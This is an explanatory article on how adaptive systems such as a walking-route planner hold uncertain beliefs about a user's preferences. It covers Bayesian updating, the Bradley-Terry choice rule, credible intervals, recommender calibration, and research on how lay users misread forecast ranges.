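# Explaining uncertain models of people's preferences to users without training in probability

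## How a system comes to hold an uncertain belief about what someone likes

An adaptive system is software or a robot that changes its behaviour for one person according to what it has inferred about them. Examples include shopping sites that recommend products, and assistive robots and chat assistants that adjust to a user's tastes. Jameson (2008), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, described two steps common to such systems. They build a model of the user from evidence such as purchases and ratings, then use it to decide what to do. The part that predicts which options a person will favour is the preference model. The evidence for it is often only a few choices, so some systems store several possible preferences, with a probability for each.

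Explaining that spread to the person it describes is a separate problem from computing it. Lay users, who have no training in probability or statistics, can struggle with probabilities and with pictures of uncertainty. In *CURE2026*, the outline of a workshop on the subject, Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026) wrote that there is still no consensus on guidelines for communicating uncertainty.

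### A walker and a quieter street

For example, a system that plans walking routes can send a walker to work along a main road, which is the shortest way, or through side streets, which are quieter but take longer. To choose well, it needs to estimate how many extra minutes this walker will accept for a quieter route. We define the walker's value as the length of detour, in minutes, that the walker would accept half the time.

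A more pleasant walking route can realistically add several minutes to a trip. Quercia, Schifanella and Aiello (2014), in *The Shortest Path to Happiness*, computed beautiful, quiet and happy routes between London landmarks and found them 12% longer than the shortest ones on average, or roughly seven and a half minutes. Their scores came from about 3,300 people voting on pairs of street scenes. The scores therefore measure what a crowd perceives and don't show whether any one walker would spend seven extra minutes on a more pleasant route.

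Learning the individual answer from behaviour is an old idea. Rogers, Fiechter and Langley (1999), in *A Route Advice Agent that Models Driver Preferences*, built a planner for cars that scored each route by adding up its driving time, length, turns and intersections, each multiplied by a preference weight, a number for how much one feature of an option matters to a person. They called the ratio of two weights an exchange rate. If the rate between time and turns is 30, a driver will accept up to 30 extra seconds of driving to avoid one turn. The walker's value is also an exchange rate, between minutes and noise. To test the learning, the team had 24 people rank four routes for each of 20 trips around Palo Alto. Weights fitted to each person predicted that person's rankings better than chance, though far from perfectly. A single set fitted to everybody did about as well as chance. The study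 tested whether the planner could learn people's own preferences, but not how to explain the weights to drivers.

### A rule for how people choose

The planner uses probability because it has access to the walker's choices but not to the value behind them. A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain), often written as a percentage; a fair coin has probability 0.5, or 50%, of landing heads. If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, their probabilities add up to 1. For events that repeat, a probability matches a frequency, so among many days with a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30 in every 100. The walker's value is a single fact about one person, so here a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports each candidate value.

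The planner also needs a rule linking values to choices. A strict rule, on which the walker accepts every detour below their value and refuses every longer one, breaks down the first time somebody takes the main road on a whim. The usual softer rule is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their values:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

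Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. As the difference grows, the chance approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, traced the rule to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928 and its rediscovery by Bradley and Terry in 1952, and collected about two dozen arguments for it. One is that odds ought to multiply: somebody who favours A over B at 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, should favour A over C at 6 to 1. The main rival, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, usually fits data almost identically, so the choice between the two matters little. What the rule leaves out matters more. It remains standard in robotics, but *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points out that it typically assumes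 people respond only to which option is better, regardless of what they were paying attention to. That assumption fails if, for example, a walker never noticed the second route on the screen.

The chance that the walker accepts a detour is the logistic function of ((value minus detour) divided by 2). The divisor, in minutes, sets how erratic the walker is, and a larger divisor brings every choice closer to a coin toss.

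### One choice, worked by hand

Suppose the planner considers three possible values, 2, 6 and 10 minutes, and gives each a starting probability of one third. The walker then accepts a 4-minute detour. If the value were 2, the chance of accepting would be 0.27, because (2 − 4) / 2 is −1 and the logistic function of −1 is 0.27. For a value of 6 the chance is 0.73, and for 10 it is 0.95. Statisticians call these three chances likelihoods. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

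| Possible value | Before the choice | Chance of accepting 4 minutes | Product | After the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33% | 0.27 | 0.090 | 14% |
| 6 minutes | 33% | 0.73 | 0.244 | 37% |
| 10 minutes | 33% | 0.95 | 0.318 | 49% |

The last column shows the posterior distribution, the probabilities a model gives to each possible preference after seeing the person's choices. The value 10 is now the most probable, but 2 is still possible. If the walker next refuses an 8-minute detour, the same calculation gives a probability of about a quarter to 2, half to 6 and a quarter to 10.

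A working planner would allow for every value in between. After a handful of choices, its posterior might be a bell curve with a mean of 6 minutes and a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation measures the curve's width. About two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 3 and 9 minutes. A range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability is called a credible interval, and here the 90% credible interval runs from about 1 to 11 minutes. If the planner has two weights to learn, such as those for quiet and greenery, the equivalent is an area on a plane, called a credible region.

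Real systems rarely produce such a neat curve. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines Bayes' rule with the Bradley-Terry model and approximates the posterior, because the exact one has no formula. Other systems keep a list of candidate weights. *Personalised electric vehicle charging stop planning through online estimators* (Shafipour, Stein and Ahipasaoglu, 2024) describes a planner that holds many guesses about one driver, drops those that repeatedly fail to predict the driver's chosen route, and creates new ones from those that succeed.

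### What "6 minutes" hides

A planner could discard the curve and keep only its midpoint. "You will accept 6 extra minutes" is a point estimate, a single best guess with no indication of how far off it may be. The estimate would be the same whether the standard deviation were 3 minutes or half a minute, but the planner should behave differently in the two cases. With a standard deviation of 3, there is a better than one-in-three chance that the walker's value is below 5, so even a 5-minute detour is somewhat risky.

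Using only the point estimate also distorts forecasts. With a value of 6, the choice rule gives an 18% chance that the walker will accept a 9-minute detour. Averaging over the whole curve gives 25%, because the walker may like quiet more than the point estimate suggests. The 25% is a predictive probability, the chance the model assigns to a particular future choice after accounting for both uncertainty about the person's preferences and inconsistency in their choices.

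A best guess can also be unreasonable without any sign that it is. Rogers and colleagues fitted weights for one driver under which an extra turn made a route better if the route was also more than 1,027 feet longer. They attributed this to unbalanced training data, probably correctly, but nothing in the weights marked that number as doubtful.

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, give an example from robotics. A robot arm carries coffee over a laptop, and the user pushes it away, which also moves it away from a nearby table. A robot that keeps only a best guess about the user's preferences will then avoid both, although the user may not have minded the arm being near the table. A robot that also tracks its uncertainty is confident that the user wants it to avoid the laptop but unsure about the table. Their results come from simulated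 users.

### Why the curve may be wide

The simplest cause of uncertainty is that the system has seen few choices. Wang and colleagues note that the posterior then stays close to the prior. More choices reduce the uncertainty, but slowly, since halving the walker's standard deviation takes roughly four times as many.

A system can also remain uncertain because a person chooses inconsistently. With a divisor of 8 instead of 2 in the first update, which represents a very erratic walker, the accepted detour moves the three beliefs only to about 26%, 33% and 40%. With a divisor of 0.5, for a very steady walker, the same choice drops the belief in the value of 2 below 1%. Inconsistency is common even when people rate their own tastes. In *Neuroscientific User Models* (2018), people rated the same film trailers several times, and only 35% of the response patterns were constant; half contained two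 different ratings for one item, and 15% contained three or more. Anybody can also give an ambiguous answer when two options are nearly alike, as *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) notes. Some recent designs therefore try to learn how noisy a person's answers are. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) includes learners that are uncertain about how a person responds as well as about their weights, and the system in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which tunes vibration feedback, asks users how confident they are in each choice. More data can pin down an erratic walker's value without making the next choice predictable.

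Tastes also change with time and setting. Losey and O'Malley's equations include a term, separate from the noise in each correction, that lets the user's preferences drift a little between rounds. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* instead assumes that taste stays constant over a session of 40 rounds, which seems fair for a session but much less so for a year of commuting. If the walker's value is 2 minutes on weekday mornings and 10 on Sundays, a model that assumes one fixed taste will settle near 6, which is wrong in both cases, and its uncertainty will shrink around that estimate as it gets more data.

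These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. Rogers and colleagues could not tell whether their prediction errors came from inconsistent people or from something missing in the model, such as a dislike of one particular intersection. The distinction matters to the walker, who might wait for the system to learn more if told "we have only seen you choose four times", but might add a new setting if told "you choose differently at weekends". The walker can't tell which explanation applies from "somewhere between 1 and 11 minutes" alone.

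### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

Most people have seen a different kind of interval, the confidence interval, in opinion polls or news about medicine. It is a range made by a procedure that, over repeated samples, would produce ranges containing the true value a stated percentage of the time. That percentage describes the procedure and need not be the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. A confidence region is the same thing in two or more dimensions.

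*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) uses a lost submarine to show how confidence intervals differ from credible intervals. The submarine is 10 metres long with a hatch at its exact middle, and two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. Each bubble is equally likely to surface on either side of the hatch, so the stretch between them contains the hatch in half of all repetitions, which makes it a valid 50% confidence interval. But if the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, they must have come from opposite ends, and the stretch is certain to contain the hatch. If they surface half a metre apart, the stretch contains the hatch only about 5% of the time. A 50% credible interval, calculated from the same bubbles and assuming every location was equally likely beforehand, has a 50% probability of containing the hatch however far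 apart the bubbles are.

In simple problems, such as estimating the average of bell-shaped data with no prior information, the two kinds of interval are numerically the same, which helps to explain why even trained people mix them up. For the walker, the credible interval can be stated in the way a lay user would want: "Given these choices, there is a 90% chance that your value lies between about 1 and 11 minutes." But the interval depends on the starting probabilities and the choice rule. If those are poor, calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen, will be poor too.

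### When the reader is the subject

The prediction "you will probably accept about 6 extra minutes" is about the walker reading it, whose own estimate may well be more accurate than the planner's. This differs from a rain forecast, which concerns something its reader cannot yet know.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch and then report how much each of nine attributes had counted. They compared the reports with weights fitted to the choices. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw the same choices, and earned money for accuracy, did worse. An adaptive system is in roughly the same position as those observers, because it only has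 behaviour to go on.

This is good evidence about people's own preferences, with two cautions. First, the standard of comparison was itself a model fitted to 100 choices, and a planner that has seen only four choices has much weaker grounds for contradicting its user. Second, individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and no trait the researchers measured predicted who would be accurate.

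But in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of parents choosing schools, the weights people said they used would have led to a different choice from the weights implied by their decisions in about 16% of cases. Stated preferences can also change as people see their options. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes clinicians who set targets for a radiation plan and then revise them once they see the trade-offs, so its system treats a stated limit as a noisy observation. It is best to treat what the walker says the same way, as strong evidence that can still be wrong.

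The uncertainty is worth showing only if the walker can do something with it. A wide range might prompt them to correct the planner by explaining that they took the long way twice because of roadworks. They might also override the suggestion on a morning when they are late, or hold off judging the planner until it has data on more of their choices. Jameson warned that users who overestimate such a system may rely on it excessively, and showing only "6 minutes" does little to prevent that. A walker who has seen how wide the range is also knows why it would help to answer the planner's question about whether 9 minutes would be too many on a Sunday.

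## Choosing what to tell the user: weights, predicted choices or behaviour

The planner's posterior distribution for the walker is a bell curve with a mean of 6 minutes and a standard deviation of 3. The planner could use this curve to tell the walker how much quiet seems to matter to them, how likely they are to take a particular detour, which of tonight's routes they will probably like best, or what it will suggest. A designer has to choose among these before deciding between a sentence, a bar and a set of dots, because even an excellent picture is little use if it shows something the walker doesn't want to know.

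### From sampled preferences to their consequences

The same procedure can produce all of these statements. The planner draws possible preferences at random from the posterior, works out the consequence of each, and summarises the consequences. Stein and Williamson (2022) point out in *Evaluating Bayesian Model Visualisations* that the usual ways of fitting such models allow this, because they can produce a set of samples.

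Suppose the planner is about to offer a 4-minute detour. The table uses eight values, spaced to represent the bell curve evenly, but a real system would draw thousands at random. The last column applies the earlier logistic choice rule, with a divisor of 2.

| Sampled value | Above 4 minutes? | Chance of accepting a 4-minute detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 minutes | no | 21% |
| 3.3 minutes | no | 41% |
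| 4.5 minutes | yes | 56% |
| 5.5 minutes | yes | 68% |
| 6.5 minutes | yes | 78% |
| 7.5 minutes | yes | 85% |
| 8.7 minutes | yes | 91% |
| 10.6 minutes | yes | 96% |
| **Summary** | 6 of 8, or 75% | average of 67% |

If the model has several weights, each draw has to include all of them, because drawing them separately would lose any correlation between them.

The planner now has two true statements to choose from. It gives a 75% probability that the walker values quiet at more than 4 minutes, and a 67% probability that the walker will take a 4-minute detour next time. The 75% is a posterior probability about the walker's lasting taste, that is, whether they would accept such a detour more often than not. The 67% is a predictive probability about one trip. It is lower because people choose inconsistently. A walker whose value is 6.5 minutes counts as a full "yes" in the middle column but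 still turns the detour down about one time in five.

Inconsistency pulls predictions towards 50%, so for unlikely choices the prediction is the higher of the two figures. The planner is only 16% sure that the walker's value is above 9 minutes, but it gives a 25% chance that they will accept a 9-minute detour. If the walker's value really is 6 minutes, then as the planner sees more choices, its 75% confidence will approach 100%, while its 67% prediction will level off at about 73%.

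A walker deciding whether to save "prefers quiet streets" as a setting therefore needs the 75%, and one wondering whether tonight's suggestion will suit them needs the 67%. If the planner shows a walker the figure that answers the other question, it will mislead them even though it calculated the figure correctly.

Like an interval, a predictive probability doesn't show whether the doubt comes from too little data or from inconsistent choices. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) separates the two sources for music streaming. It uses a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, to describe the chance that listeners play a song instead of skipping it. Each play adds 1 to the first parameter and each skip adds 1 to the second, and the predicted chance of a play is the first divided by their sum.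 If both start at 1, the predicted chance is 50% both for a listener with no history and for one with 50 plays and 50 skips. A few more plays would raise the new listener's figure a lot and the other listener's hardly at all.

### The questions a user can ask

Stein and Williamson classified the questions that people can ask a Bayesian model, which updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. A question can concern something observable, such as a future choice, or something latent, which nobody sees directly, such as a preference weight. People can ask which one, how much, or how sure. Stein and Williamson use investments as their example, but the classification also applies to the walker.

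| | What the walker will do (observable) | What the walker likes (latent) |
|---|---|---|
| Which one? | Which of tonight's routes am I most likely to take? | Does quiet matter more to me than greenery? |
| How much? | How long a detour would I accept four times out of five? (about 2 minutes) | How many minutes is quiet worth to me? (about 6) |
| How sure? | How likely am I to take a 4-minute detour? (67%) | How likely is it that my value is above 4 minutes? (75%) |

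People can ask each of these before the system has any data ("what did you assume about me at the start?") or afterwards. They can also add a supposition, such as "what if it's raining?" That makes 24 kinds of question, too many for a single screen to answer well. Stein and Williamson intended the map for planning user studies, and suggest running an exploratory study with a group of users to find out which questions matter to them. A designer could run the same kind of study to choose what to display.

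Even professionals easily mix up similar questions. Stein and Williamson cite work by Eddy in which 95 out of 100 physicians, given a positive mammogram and the test's error rates, estimated the wrong quantity and greatly overestimated the chance of cancer. The walker's 75% and 67% are at least as easy to confuse, although the physicians' problem concerned disease rather than anyone's preferences.

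### Reporting the weights

The preference weights are closest to what the system stores, so reporting them lets users correct a mistake at its source. But people don't naturally think about their tastes in exact numbers. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of saying that 30 days of holiday are 2.5 times better than 28. Most people know that they prefer 30 but could not supply the 2.5. The paper also reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so the wording of the question affects the answer.

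In the first of three studies by Pommeranz and colleagues, 32 people, mainly students and researchers in information technology, described their holiday preferences in several ways. In one task, they moved through 27 combinations of location, accommodation and type of trip, changing one feature at a time, to find their favourite and then their least favourite. If each feature simply adds its own amount to a holiday's appeal, the favourite should have the best option for every feature and the least favourite should have the worst, so the two should have no options in common. But for 34% of participants, the two holidays shared at least one option. Pommeranz and colleagues concluded that scoring features independently does not suit everyone. For example, someone who likes camping in the Mediterranean but hates it in the Alps has no single weight for camping. Indifference could produce the same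 overlap, though, since a person who doesn't care where they sleep has no reason to change the accommodation.

The study tested how people express their own preferences, not how they understand a system's account of them, but it still suggests caution about showing raw weights. "Quiet: 0.83" would mean nothing to most walkers, whereas "about 6 extra minutes for a quiet route" at least uses a familiar unit. Describing preferences in ordinary language removes the numbers but can still treat the features as independent.

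### Predicted ratings and the confidence in them

Recommenders for films and books more often report a predicted rating. Many calculate only a point estimate, but some produce a probability for every rating on the scale. *A Lightweight Method for Modeling Confidence in Recommendations with Learned Beta Distributions* (Knyazev and Oosterhuis, 2023) describes an early lightweight design. The model represents each person and each item by a list of numbers. It sets the mean of a beta distribution according to how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and uses a separate calculation on the same lists to set how concentrated the distribution is. It then divides the distribution into bands, one for each star rating.

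Two predictions can therefore have the same mean but give very different chances of each rating. Suppose two films both have a mean of 4 stars, and the rating bands are of equal width. For the first film, the parameters of the beta distribution are 3 and 1, which represents weak evidence. It has a 49% chance of 5 stars, a 30% chance of 4, and a 22% chance of 3 or fewer. For the second, the parameters are 30 and 10. It has about a 75% chance of 4 stars and only about a 2% chance of 3 or fewer, so it is a much safer choice.

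How much someone will like a film and how sure the system is are separate quantities, but people have good reason to confuse them, because the two tend to go together in their own judgements. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites an earlier field experiment on the film site MovieLens, in which members were surer of their expectations when those expectations were extreme. Someone used to that pattern might well read "90% sure" as "you'll love it" when the system is 90% sure that they will find the film mediocre. The experiment measured people's confidence in their own forecasts, so it doesn't show how they read a system's confidence.

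The spread of a predicted rating also depends on the rating itself, not just on the amount of data behind it. Coscrato and Bridge (2023), in *Estimating and Evaluating the Uncertainty of Rating Predictions and Top-n Recommendations*, warn about this for OrdRec, an older recommender that also gives a probability to each rating. A predicted rating can only be close to 5 stars if nearly all the probability is on 5, which forces the spread to be small. The same is true of the beta distribution. The weak-evidence curve above has a standard deviation of about 0.8 stars. Moving its mean up to 4.9 with the same strength of evidence shrinks that to 0.3, about the same as the strong-evidence curve. A display that turns the spread into a confidence score would then show high confidence for nearly every film with a very high predicted rating, however little data supports it. It is safer to state the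 predicted rating and the amount of data separately, as in "we think you'd give this about 4 stars, but we have only seen you rate two films like it".

Users may also be better than the system at predicting their own ratings. Chen and colleagues analysed 551 cases in which MovieLens members predicted their rating of a film and then rated it at least a day later. The members' forecasts correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. This is direct evidence about people's own preferences, but it only covers films that the members went on to rate. Members had a smaller advantage in ordering films. Given two films that a member later rated differently, the member's forecasts ordered them correctly 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference too small to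 be statistically reliable. So there is somewhat more reason to use a recommender to tell people which of two films they will prefer than how many stars they will give one.

### Ranks and behaviour

Statements about how options rank can also be ambiguous. Suppose the walker rates routes, and the planner predicts with certainty that a familiar side street would get 4 stars. For the canal path, it predicts a 60% chance of 5 stars and a 40% chance of 1. The side street has the higher expected rating, 4 against 3.4, but the canal path has a 60% chance of ranking first. If a good walk means at least 4 stars, the side street is certain to be good, while the canal path has a 40% chance of being bad. Telling the walker that the canal path is "60% likely to be your favourite" would be true, but could lead them to choose a walk they hate.

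*RecForUS* (Cohen, Domb and colleagues, 2025) matches different summaries to different aims. The system starts with a probability distribution over each item's score and calculates the chance that the item comes first, second, third and so on. For a playlist, where the aim is to include as many suitable songs as possible, it picks the songs most likely to be among the top few. For a shortlist of job applicants, where even one bad pick is a serious problem, it looks for the group most likely to be exactly the top few. For search results, where order matters, it picks the results with the highest expected scores. The three methods can give different lists from the same distributions. *RecForUS* is a demonstration in which visitors choose songs for an avatar with similar taste and compare their list with the algorithm's, so they are guessing somebody else's preferences. Cohen and colleagues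 did not test whether people understand these rank probabilities.

Ranking by the chance of a good result doesn't always help either, because it needs good probability estimates. Coscrato and Bridge ordered films by the probability of a rating of at least 4, using six methods of estimating uncertainty. Compared with ordering by predicted rating, the lists were more accurate for two methods, equally accurate for one and less accurate for three.

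The remaining option is to describe what the system will do. If the planner suggests a quiet route whenever it estimates at least a 50% chance that the walker will accept, it will suggest detours of up to 6 minutes. The planner can tell the walker, "I'll suggest quieter routes that add no more than 6 minutes." This message contains no probability, and the walker can check it by using the planner for a week. A robot could similarly describe how it will move.

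But that sentence hides the uncertainty as much as a point estimate does. To show the uncertainty, the planner can sample values and work out the limit it would use if it knew each one to be correct. It could then tell the user something like "for now I'll stop at 6 minutes, but once I know you better the limit could be anywhere from about 1 to 11". None of the studies above tested weights, ratings, ranks and behaviour against one another with lay users. On the reasoning so far, weights suit someone who wants to correct the system, and predicted choices or behaviour suit someone deciding whether to follow it.

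### Checking the percentages

Whichever quantity the designer chooses, it must be calibrated before users see it. Calibrated in the earlier sense means that walkers should accept about 67% of the detours to which the planner gives a 67% chance. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) covers systems that are calibrated in another sense, in that they match, for example, the mix of genres in a list to the mix in a person's history.

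To test calibration, researchers hide some of the choices or ratings that people have made, have the system predict them, and compare the predictions with the hidden data. Suppose a planner predicts 100 hidden choices about whether to accept a detour. It gives 60 of the detours about a 70% chance of being accepted, and people accepted 45 of these, or 75%. It gives the other 40 about a 30% chance, and people accepted 16, or 40%. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the choices, which is 7 points, or 0.07. For predicted ratings with 80% credible intervals, researchers check whether the intervals contain about 80% of the hidden ratings.

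This test can only check statements about things that can be observed. The walker's value can't be, so no record of choices can directly confirm the planner's 75% probability that it exceeds 4 minutes. A planner with a flawed choice rule might predict choices quite well and still describe the taste behind them badly. This is a good reason to prefer predicted choices when a screen has to show a percentage. The test also pools many people, so if a planner is too confident about erratic walkers and not confident enough about steady ones, the errors can cancel out.

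Good calibration is also not enough. A system that gives every detour a 60% chance of being accepted is perfectly calibrated if people accept 60% of them, but it can't help anyone decide which predictions to trust. Researchers therefore also check whether the system makes larger errors when it is less confident.

In September 2026, Pires, da Silva and Durão published the results of both checks for six recommenders in *A Systematic Analysis of Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Distribution-based Recommender Systems*. They used ratings of films, television and jokes, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within half a point of the real rating. The results for three of the six recommenders show how far the checks can diverge.

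| Recommender | Calibration error (0 is best) | Correlation of confidence with error (−1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| OrdRec | 0.00 on all three datasets | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| PRLightGCN | 0.36 to 0.69 | −0.26 to −0.36 |
| Learned beta distributions | 0.10 to 0.26 | −0.15 to 0.01 |

OrdRec's calibration error of zero on three datasets is suspiciously good. Pires and colleagues explain it as a nearly constant confidence that happens to match OrdRec's overall accuracy, but it might also partly reflect how the test sorts predictions into bands. PRLightGCN separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones better, but its confidence percentages were far off. All the recommenders did poorly on the joke ratings. This may be partly because those ratings run from −10 to 10, and the test requires predictions to be within half a point, which is much harder on that scale than on a five-star one.

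Knyazev and Oosterhuis reported that confidence tracked accuracy considerably better in their learned beta distributions than in rival models, but Pires and colleagues found almost no relationship on two of the three datasets. Pires and colleagues attributed much of the general problem to the small number of ratings per person and to models that assume a bell-like curve when real ratings often pile up at 5 stars. They concluded that current methods are not ready for production use.

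Older results were equally uneven. Coscrato and Bridge compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty on ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. In each dataset, they hid the most recent fifth of the ratings from 10,000 people. OrdRec was one of the two best methods at anticipating errors on individual ratings, the opposite of what Pires and colleagues found. Two other methods were both built on the past errors of the same kind of recommender, but on MovieLens one was generally more uncertain about films with many ratings and the other about films with few. The confidence figure a user sees can therefore depend heavily on a choice of method that they haven't been told about.

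Recommenders built on language models have not solved the problem. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models rank 20 candidates, such as books or news stories. They then tested how well eight signals flagged rankings that left the person's actual choice out of the top ten. On the same 4,000 cases, the order of the signals from best to worst differed between two models. In the standard condition, nearly half of one model's rankings simply repeated or reversed the order of the candidates in the prompt. Both models were small, so larger ones may do better. Wu and colleagues also stress that flagging likely failures differs from calibration, so a signal that flags them well may still give inaccurate percentages.

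All of these tests used records of people's ratings and choices. They show whether a system's confidence is reliable enough to display, but not how users would interpret it.

### Why preferences have no answer key

A weather forecaster can check a forecast of rain against what fell, but a prediction about someone's preferences can only be checked with that person, who may give a different answer next time. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) gives details of the trailer experiment described earlier, in which 67 people rated five trailers five times each. Depending on the trailer, between 50% and 90% of people changed their rating at least once.

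That inconsistency limits how accurate any recommender can be. Jasberg and Sizov calculated that even a recommender that knew each person's average rating for each trailer would typically miss by about 0.73 stars. They included only the cases in which somebody's rating changed. Adding the cases in which it stayed the same lowers the figure to roughly 0.58.

Chen and colleagues treat a rating as the sum of the film's general appeal, how generous the person is with stars, how well the film suits that person, and the effect of the occasion, including the person's mood and who they are with. A prediction made before the occasion cannot account for its effect. They also cite studies in which people who were shown a predicted rating gave ratings closer to it, so a recommender that displays its predictions partly shapes the ratings later used to test them.

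Records of behaviour are even harder to check a model against. Someone may click on an item out of curiosity, or leave a page open while doing something else. Coscrato (2024), in *Uncertainty in Recommender Systems*, uses "label uncertainty" for the chance that a recorded preference is wrong, and distinguishes it from uncertainty in the prediction. The behaviour that a system counts can also change people's tastes. Many recommenders treat every repeated play of a song as further evidence that the listener likes it, but Sguerra and colleagues note that interest in a new song tends to rise over the first few plays and then fall as people tire of it. A later play may therefore be weaker evidence than an earlier one of what someone wants to hear next.

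Designers can use repeated ratings to catch overconfident predictions. If the two ratings typically differ by half a star when someone rates the same film twice, an estimated prediction error of a tenth of a star is too small. Designers can check this before launch by asking a few dozen users to rate the same items twice.

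## How people misread intervals and confidence regions

A range is the easiest way to show lay users how unsure a system is about their preferences. A designer with little space might shorten the walker's 90% credible interval to "you accept 1 to 11 extra minutes", or draw a bar with those two ends. Both versions omit the probability and the quantity that the range describes, so readers have to guess both.

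Researchers have studied those guesses mostly using weather forecasts, flood forecasts and scientific charts. None of the experiments below tested people's beliefs about their own preferences, so applying their results to the walker is an inference.

### A range read as a definite fact

Readers often mistake a credible interval, which describes one unknown number, for a statement of definite facts. This is called the deterministic construal error. Joslyn and Savelli discovered it by accident, as they describe in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021). In the experiments behind their 2013 paper, *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, people saw a best forecast for the day's high temperature and another for the night's low. A bracket around each forecast showed the range that had an 80% chance of containing the real temperature, and a prominent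 key explained every number. When asked for the most likely daytime high, many people gave the top of the bracket, and for the night-time low they gave the bottom. 36% of participants thought the bracket showed how far the temperature would fall between day and night.

Joslyn and Savelli then tried to prevent the error by changing the picture. They used broken lines, blurred the ends, moved the key inside the forecast, and added a separate line joining the real high and low, but the error stayed about as common. People even made it when the forecast was a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, although they had to add or subtract to reach the wrong answer. Only removing the picture worked. When a plain sentence gave an 80% chance that the high would be between two temperatures, 94% of people identified the forecast high and low correctly, and their decisions were as good as with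 the bracket.

People can misread uncertainty described in text too. Joslyn and Savelli cite a survey in which most German respondents thought a 30% chance of rain meant that it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

"You accept 1 to 11 extra minutes" can be misread as a definite statement in at least two ways. Walkers may take it as a rule that any detour of up to 11 minutes is fine, although the planner gives only about a one-in-seven chance that they would accept an 11-minute detour. They may also think it describes how much their taste varies, with a limit of 1 minute on a rushed morning and 11 on a free Sunday. This second misreading closely resembles the mistake about day and night, which Joslyn and Savelli think people make partly because weather sites often show a daily high and low. Walkers likewise know that their patience changes from day to day, so the error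 is plausible for preference intervals, but none of the studies discussed here tested it.

The planner assumes the walker's preference has one fixed value and is still estimating it. A walker who mistakenly thinks the planner has already learned how their moods change has little reason to answer its questions or correct it.

One possible remedy is to state the wrong reading and rule it out. In an experiment that Joslyn and Savelli describe, fewer people misunderstood a chance of rain when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. The text for the walker might say, "You probably have a usual limit, but we don't know it yet. The range shows how much we still have to learn, not how much your taste changes." This wording needs testing, because explanations can fail. In another of the temperature experiments, the error was as common as before when an experimenter read the key aloud, but people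 made fewer errors after using the forecast once.

Researchers can test for this error by showing people the display and asking what it means before mentioning uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli argue that most studies miss it because their instructions or questions reveal that the display is about uncertainty.

These misreadings don't justify hiding the interval. People who saw only a single temperature still expected outcomes to vary, and they expected a wider spread than people who saw the interval.

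### What people imagine inside and outside the range

Someone who understands that the range describes an unknown number can still misjudge where the number is likely to be. The walker's posterior is a bell curve, so there is a 26% chance that the value is between 5 and 7 minutes, but only an 11% chance that it is between 9 and 11. A reader who spreads the probability evenly from 1 to 11 would give each of these a 20% chance and miss the 10% chance that the value is outside the range.

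*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013) tested how people think probability is spread within an interval. Students were told the average annual rainfall of a fictitious town and given an interval around it, such as a 95% chance that a year's total would be within 12 inches of the average. They then quickly estimated the chance that next year's total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches. If rainfall follows a bell curve, the correct answers are about 38%, 68% and 86%. Each student saw four intervals with different probabilities, all taken from roughly the same curve. The researchers worked out which shape of curve best matched each student's three answers.

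| Probability inside the interval | Students whose answers best fitted a flat curve | Equivalent interval for the walker |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 of 194 | 3.5 to 8.5 minutes |
| 75% | 48 of 194 | 2.5 to 9.5 minutes |
| 90% | 85 of 194 | 1 to 11 minutes |
| 95% | 94 of 194 | 0 to 12 minutes |

With the 95% interval, students in the flat group underestimated the chance of a total within 6 inches by about 20 percentage points. Each student was classified by fitting a curve to only three answers, so any one classification is rough, but the trend across the four intervals is strong. It suggests that the usual 90% and 95% intervals are poor choices for lay users who need a sense of where the value probably is.

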